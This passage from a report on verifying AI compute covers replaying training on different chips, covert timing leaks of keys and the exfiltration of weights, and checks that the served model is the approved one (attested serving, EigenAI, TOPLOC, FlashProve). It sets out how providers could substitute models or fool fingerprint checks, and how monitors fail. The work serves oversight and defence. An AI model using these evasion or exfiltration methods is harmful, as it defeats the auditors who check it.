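According to *OPEN-1B*, auditors can replay Open-1B's training steps on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs, the x86 processors common in servers, and the ARM processors common in phones. The table assumes that the auditor replays the affected step.

| Fault | Would the hashes differ? |
|---|---|
| One defective NVIDIA H100 in the original run | Yes, on any healthy machine |
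| A flaw or malicious circuit in every H100 | Probably not on another H100; almost certainly on an Apple GPU or an x86 processor |
| A change that a factory or design tool made to several companies' chips | Yes, unless the chips all produce the same wrong bits |
| An error in code that RepOps, Gensyn's arithmetic library, uses on every chip | No |
| A circuit that leaks secrets but computes correctly | No |

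The four kinds of hardware are less independent than they look. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes NVIDIA's H100s, Apple's chips and many of AMD's x86 processors. A few companies supply most chip-design software. Apple also puts its GPU and ARM processor on the same chip, so an auditor who replays a step on both has used only one chip.

The check can still work if the chips come from the same factory, because an attacker would have to make differently designed circuits return exactly the same wrong bits at the same point in training. That is much harder than corrupting one design.

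RepOps makes it somewhat easier for the same fault in two companies' chips to go unnoticed, because every chip rounds the same numbers in the same order. Suppose a corrupt design tool changed the multipliers in both chips so that they gave the same wrong answer for 1.37 × 2.41. If training included that multiplication, both chips would make the same error and the hashes would match. A program that did the arithmetic differently might avoid that multiplication, but it would also round differently, so its hash would not match even if the chips were sound.

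Most of Open-1B's matrix multiplications use 8-bit whole numbers, for which any correct method gives the same answer. Where the original run multiplied 37 by 41, an auditor's program could calculate 30 × 41 + 7 × 41 and still get 1,517. An auditor could therefore check these multiplications using a different method as well as a different chip. The remaining floating-point operations would still have to follow RepOps' conventions.

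### A chip that computes correctly and leaks

A replay compares results, so it can't detect a chip that returns the right results but also leaks secrets. For example, the chip could delay a network packet by a microsecond to signal a 1 and send it on time to signal a 0. After 256 packets, it would have leaked a 256-bit key. The packets' contents, and therefore their hashes, would be the same as those from a chip that leaks nothing.

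At Cankaya's limit of about a kilobit per second, leaking a model's weights would take centuries, but leaking that key would take a quarter of a second. If the key signs attestation quotes, whoever steals it can forge them, even though the original chip did every calculation correctly.

Replay also can't check how a chip generates its secret keys. An auditor can recompute the random numbers used in training because they follow from a published seed, but the numbers behind a secret key are supposed to be unpredictable, so the auditor has nothing to compare them with. A chip that secretly produced them with a cipher could pass every replay.

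Defenders therefore have to limit what can leave the machine. Recomputing the outputs, as in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, limits what their contents can hide, but defenders need a separate way to stop information being hidden in the timing. For messages from the verifier's devices, Cankaya proposes that the developer's own equipment receive them and forward them in batches or at random times, which removes the timing pattern.

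### How different the chips have to be

In an inexpensive experiment, researchers could run the same training steps on pairs of chips already known to be faulty and count how often both return the same wrong hash. Accidental faults should almost never cause this, except perhaps in two chips with the same design flaw.

Deliberate faults need a harder test, in which a team of attackers could plant them in simulated or reprogrammable chips to avoid the expense of manufacturing altered ones. In each trial, the attackers would control one shared cause of faults, such as the design software, the factory's copy of the circuit or the arithmetic library. Auditors who didn't know which trials contained a fault would replay small training steps on pairs of chips. Some pairs would come from the same maker, some would share only a factory or a design tool, and some would have as little in common as possible.

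The team should measure how often a fault that changes the result produces the same wrong hash on both chips. If this never happened in 300 trials of such faults on one type of chip pair, the true rate for that type would probably be below 1%, at least for faults the team could devise.

A regulator could reasonably check an NVIDIA training run on an ordinary x86 server if chips with nothing in common but the factory that made them never produced the same wrong result. If they sometimes did, the regulator would need a chip from a different factory, or one made too long ago for anyone to have rigged it to give wrong results when running RepOps.

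## Whether the model in use is the model that was checked

A verified training run ends with the hash of a file, but users never see the file. They see answers, and a well-written answer could have come from many different models. A provider can change what users get in several ways without contradicting a single training record:

- Swap the weights for those of another model. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, point out that providers can save money by secretly using a smaller one.
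- Compress the approved weights. At 16 bits each, 400 billion weights take up 800 GB. At 4 bits they take up 200 GB and need fewer chips, but some of the answers change.
- Recompile the model, which can alter its predictions or even add a backdoor.
- Put hidden instructions in front of the user's question.
- Route some requests to a different model, perhaps only at busy times.

The substitute can also be a better model. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* mentions that a company could secretly use a more expensive model to inflate its performance figures. A developer could likewise give safety evaluators a more cautious model than it gives the public.

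*AViD Workshop 2026*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proof of which model version is running as both technically feasible and commercially useful. With such proof, an auditor could tell whether an earlier evaluation still applies. Developers also have a reason to want it, because it would help them notice an insider tampering with their servers.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Main cost | What the verifier still has to trust |
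|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing the weights on the server | The approved file is on the machine | A few minutes of reading | The server's own software |
| Attested serving | A known program loaded the approved weights | Slightly slower answers | The chip maker, the program and the building's guards |
| Rerunning sampled requests | The sampled answers fit the approved model | Spare chips, and access to the weights | Whoever does the rerunning |
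| Proof | The checked words are the ones the approved model would choose | Far more GPU time than the answer itself | The verifying program and the source of the model's fingerprint |

### Checking the file and the server

The easiest check is to hash the model file in use and compare the result with the hash of the approved file. A server that reads and hashes a gigabyte per second can hash a 200 GB model in under four minutes. This works well for catching mistakes and faults, such as an engineer installing last month's version or a disk damaging the file. It does very little against a dishonest provider, whose server can hash the approved file and then use a different model to answer users.

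With attested serving, the hardware signs a statement about the program that loads and hashes the weights. The statement also has to cover the standing instructions, the compiled code and any add-on from fine-tuning, since each can change the model's answers while the main weights file stays the same.

An attested server can run the checked model while a router in front of it sends some customers' requests to other machines. The customer's software can prevent this by encrypting each request so that only a machine with a valid attestation can read it. The slowdown is small, but the verifier has to trust everything that attestation depends on, including the physical security of a building that the provider may own.

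### Rerunning requests for an exact match

A verifier with a copy of the weights can put the same question to the model again and compare the answers. The company Eigen Labs has built a service, EigenAI, in which the two answers have to match bit for bit. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe how it works:

1. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software versions, the type of GPU and the random seed.
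2. An operator runs the model, encrypts the question and answer, and publishes them with a signed receipt containing their hashes.
3. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the result. A committee of verifiers then reruns the request inside trusted execution environments.
4. If fewer than two-thirds of the committee get the same bytes, the operator loses some or all of a deposit.

Alves and colleagues ran a set of 1,000 prompts repeatedly on two separate NVIDIA H100 machines, and all 10,000 runs matched. Their repeatable code ran at 95% to 98% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library. Exactness slows the computation much less here than it did for Open-1B, mainly because everyone has to use the same type of GPU. They also found that faulty memory could cause a mismatch, and now require operators to turn on error correction.

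Ten thousand matches in a row are compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 0.03%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would see about 300 honest answers fail daily. A system that takes people's deposits therefore needs a longer test, even though the real rate may well be zero.

None of the runs on an H100 matched those on an older A100, though the models' scores for possible next words differed by only about one part in ten million. The hash covered those scores as well as the words, so the text may often have been identical.

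Like the deposit that Su and colleagues proposed for training, this one is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. If an operator saves one cent by using a cheaper model and would lose a $100 deposit if caught, challenging one answer in 10,000 is enough to deter cheating. But EigenAI is also meant to settle bets on prediction markets, where a single false answer might be worth $1 million. If the chance of a challenge is 1%, the deposit would have to be over $99 million.

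Customers usually can't tell that an answer came from the wrong model, so they may never challenge it. The system also needs random checks for this reason. One honest verifier can detect a false answer, but penalizing the operator depends on honest verifiers holding two-thirds of the verifiers' combined deposits. If dishonest verifiers hold most of the deposits, they can approve the false answer or punish an honest operator.

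### Allowing for rounding

Many providers use several types of chip, and their batches change from second to second, so a verifier often can't expect an exact match. *TOPLOC* (2025) introduced a check that accepts small differences. While the model writes, the server records a locality-sensitive hash of some of the model's internal values. Unlike an ordinary hash, this lets the verifier tell how close two sets of values are.

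A fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for an answer of 1,000 tokens. The verifier runs the approved model over the finished answer and compares the internal values with the fingerprint. This is much faster than writing the answer, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together, whereas a model writing an answer produces them one at a time.

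In its experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC outside the laboratory, to train a reasoning model on answers generated by computers that the project didn't control. Checking an answer was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. Validators could check a random sample, pay for valid batches and penalise invalid ones.

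At that speed, rerunning 300 random answers takes about as much computing as writing three. If the provider makes substitutions for 1% of requests, a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one.

The fingerprint can be defeated because it depends on the text and the model that reads it. A small model could write the answer, and the approved model could then read it once to produce a genuine fingerprint. *INTELLECT-2* has its validators check the sampling of words separately from the computation. A verifier needs a check like this to find out which model chose the words.

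The random seed makes this possible. Suppose the approved model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the seed produces the random number 0.57. Numbers below 0.6 mean "yes", so "yes" is the only correct answer. Without the seed, a checker couldn't rule out "no", because the approved model gives that answer 40% of the time.

Rounding rarely changes the chosen word. If the verifier's chip calculates the probability of "yes" as 59.9% instead of 60%, the two machines disagree only when the random number falls between 0.599 and 0.6, or about once in 1,000 words. If the server uses a cheaper model that gives "yes" a probability of 50%, it will disagree with the verifier about once in ten words. Over 100 such words, that is about ten disagreements, compared with an average of 0.1 for an honest server, so a verifier could comfortably set a limit of three or four.

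In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed using the seed to catch someone who smuggles a model's weights out of a company disguised as ordinary answers. Words that encoded pieces of a weight file would be extremely unlikely given that seed. DiFR, another method from 2025, also relies on a shared seed. As in training, the provider must not be free to choose the seed. Rinberg and colleagues also cite LOGIC, which checks the probabilities of the words instead.

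### FlashProve

Rerunning works well for open models, but the customers of a closed model don't have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof would let them check an answer without the weights, but until recently such proofs were impractically slow for large models. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented a much faster system called FlashProve, which Anthropic developed with researchers from universities and the cryptography company StarkWare.

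The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. It has 400 billion weights, but as a mixture-of-experts model it uses only about 17 billion for each token. The computation needed for a proof grows with the smaller number. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, writes that the system loads the weights a piece at a time, so a single H100 is enough.

The provider starts by publishing a fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights. This takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, after which the provider has to repeat it. After answering a question, the provider produces a proof for that question and answer. If z(v) is the model's score for a possible next token v, the proof shows for each checked position t that

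yₜ = the token v with the highest z(v), given the question x and the tokens y₁ to yₜ₋₁

Here yₜ is the token that the customer received, which is the same token the committed model would have chosen at that point. It doesn't matter whether the provider used that model to write the answer, because any other method would have to give the same result.

The customer has to supply the question as well as the answer. This should expose hidden instructions, because the model's output with those instructions will usually differ from its output with the question alone. A provider with secret standing instructions would have to reveal them or find a way to prove things about them while keeping them secret.

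A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, more than 2,000 times the size of a TOPLOC fingerprint. A processor using 24 threads checks it in 17 seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one thread takes only 21 seconds. An auditor with many proofs should therefore probably check one on each thread.

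Producing the proofs takes much longer. One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second when it processes 24 requests together, and each batch takes almost four minutes. A single request processed alone takes about a minute, at 17 tokens a second. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model.

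FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a popular program for serving models, takes to read the same text as a prompt. Writing an answer usually takes more GPU time per token than reading a prompt, so the ratio would probably be lower for a normal conversation.

Few providers would spend this much GPU time to prove every answer, but they might to prove a sample. After receiving their answers, customers could choose one in 1,000 to be proved, which would add 7% to 9.5% to the GPU time by the same measure. The 300 proofs in the earlier example would take one H100 about 46 minutes.

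*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed for verification by building it on methods that hide users' prompts from the server. Those methods need a lot of extra computation, so the approach makes most sense for customers who would pay for the privacy anyway.

FlashProve's main practical limit is that the question and answer together can't exceed 1,024 tokens, which is far shorter than many real conversations. Infobae also reports that the system works only with mixture-of-experts models, reveals the model's architecture, and might leak information about the weights through how long a proof takes.

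The software is also open to doubt. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is secure. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and both gave the same result on every test proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same protocol. Someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Claude helped to optimise the verification software, which is another reason for outsiders to read it.

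### Why ordinary replies fail

FlashProve proves the token choices of a version of Maverick that calculates with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token. Most services use floating-point numbers and often pick tokens partly at random. Without producing full proofs, the researchers compared each token in 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software with the whole-number version's first choice. No reply matched at every position.

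Small disagreements are enough to explain this. Rounding can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores, and if the two versions agree on 98% of tokens, a 300-token reply has only about a 0.2% chance of matching throughout. Ticong rightly treats the result as a compatibility problem, since it doesn't suggest that anyone substituted a model, but it does mean that a provider can't simply add FlashProve to an existing service.

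FlashProve also offers a looser policy that accepts some tokens other than the committed model's first choice. This gives up the most valuable part of the guarantee, which is that the committed model would have written the text. Suppose the policy accepts any token that is at least a tenth as likely as the committed model's top choice. A smaller model trained on similar text would choose such tokens most of the time, so some of its answers could pass. The proof would then show only that the text is plausible under the committed model.

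A provider could also exploit this freedom directly. With two acceptable tokens at each of 40 positions, it could choose from about a trillion permitted versions of the answer. Tighter limits reduce this freedom but reject more answers from honest providers. The policy would still catch text to which the approved model assigns a very low probability, such as a command an intruder inserted into an ordinary reply.

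The better solution is probably to give users the integer model's own replies, at least when an answer is important enough to prove. The provider would lose random sampling, and evaluators would have to test the integer model itself. The weights in Anthropic's experiment came from a third party that had compressed them to 4 bits, so an evaluation of Meta's original release wouldn't fully cover them. A verifier who wanted to link the answers to a verified training run would also have to repeat the compression and the conversion to integers.

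Customers need to check how much of a reply a proof covers. Anthropic's main benchmark checked one token per request, which would leave almost all of a long answer unverified. Checking every token made no measurable difference to speed, so there is little reason to accept less. The fingerprint must also come from someone other than the service being checked, such as the auditor who tested the model. Otherwise a provider could publish the fingerprint of a cheaper model under the approved model's name and produce valid proofs for it.

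### When the weights are the same

Even a perfect check of the weights may not be enough. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) reports a November demonstration in which weights with matching hashes behaved differently on an Apple chip and an NVIDIA chip.

Evaluators should therefore approve a complete system instead of a model file, and test the model with the type of chip, software versions and number format that will be used to run it. A laboratory that tests a model only on its own NVIDIA machines can't vouch for how it behaves on a customer's laptop.

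This could multiply the work for large providers. In a video transcribed by Willison, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explains that the company serves Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, and that each type needs its own software. Evaluators would have to run their tests on all four. They could save time by running the full set on one and a small sample on the others, but the sample could easily miss behaviour that appears only on one chip in response to certain questions.

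Rerunning requests on the same type of chip doesn't solve this problem, because the second machine would behave just as badly. A second type of chip might reveal it, but the verifier would need a tolerance to distinguish it from ordinary rounding differences. Records of the hardware are more useful. EigenAI's receipts include the type of GPU, for example, so an auditor could refuse to rely on an answer from a system that nobody had tested.

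An integer model's arithmetic doesn't depend on the chip, so if the provider sends users exactly what the integer model produces, tests on one type of chip should also apply to the others. The looser policy loses this advantage too, because the replies can again come from floating-point software.

### What customers can use now

Google and Tinfoil already use attested serving, while Anthropic has published only a sketch of its own version.

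Rerunning is at an earlier stage. TOPLOC has worked in a real training project, and developers can use EigenAI's interface much as they use OpenAI's. But the published evidence for EigenAI comes from the company itself. Rerunning is also less suited to closed models, because their owners would have to let verifiers run the weights.

Proofs remain experimental. Anthropic had publicly committed to developing a prototype, and its code for FlashProve is now free to use. But FlashProve is listed in the repository as an unmaintained research artefact, and UA.News reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it. The start-up Attestable announced a competing system in August 2026, along with $20 million in funding. noze describes its speed figures as alpha results from a single H100, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different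 model, but it hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't confirm those speeds.

A hospital that wants to know today which model is answering its doctors would therefore do best to run an open model on attested machines. The hospital would test the model on those machines before anyone relied on it, and its own software would check the attestation on every connection.
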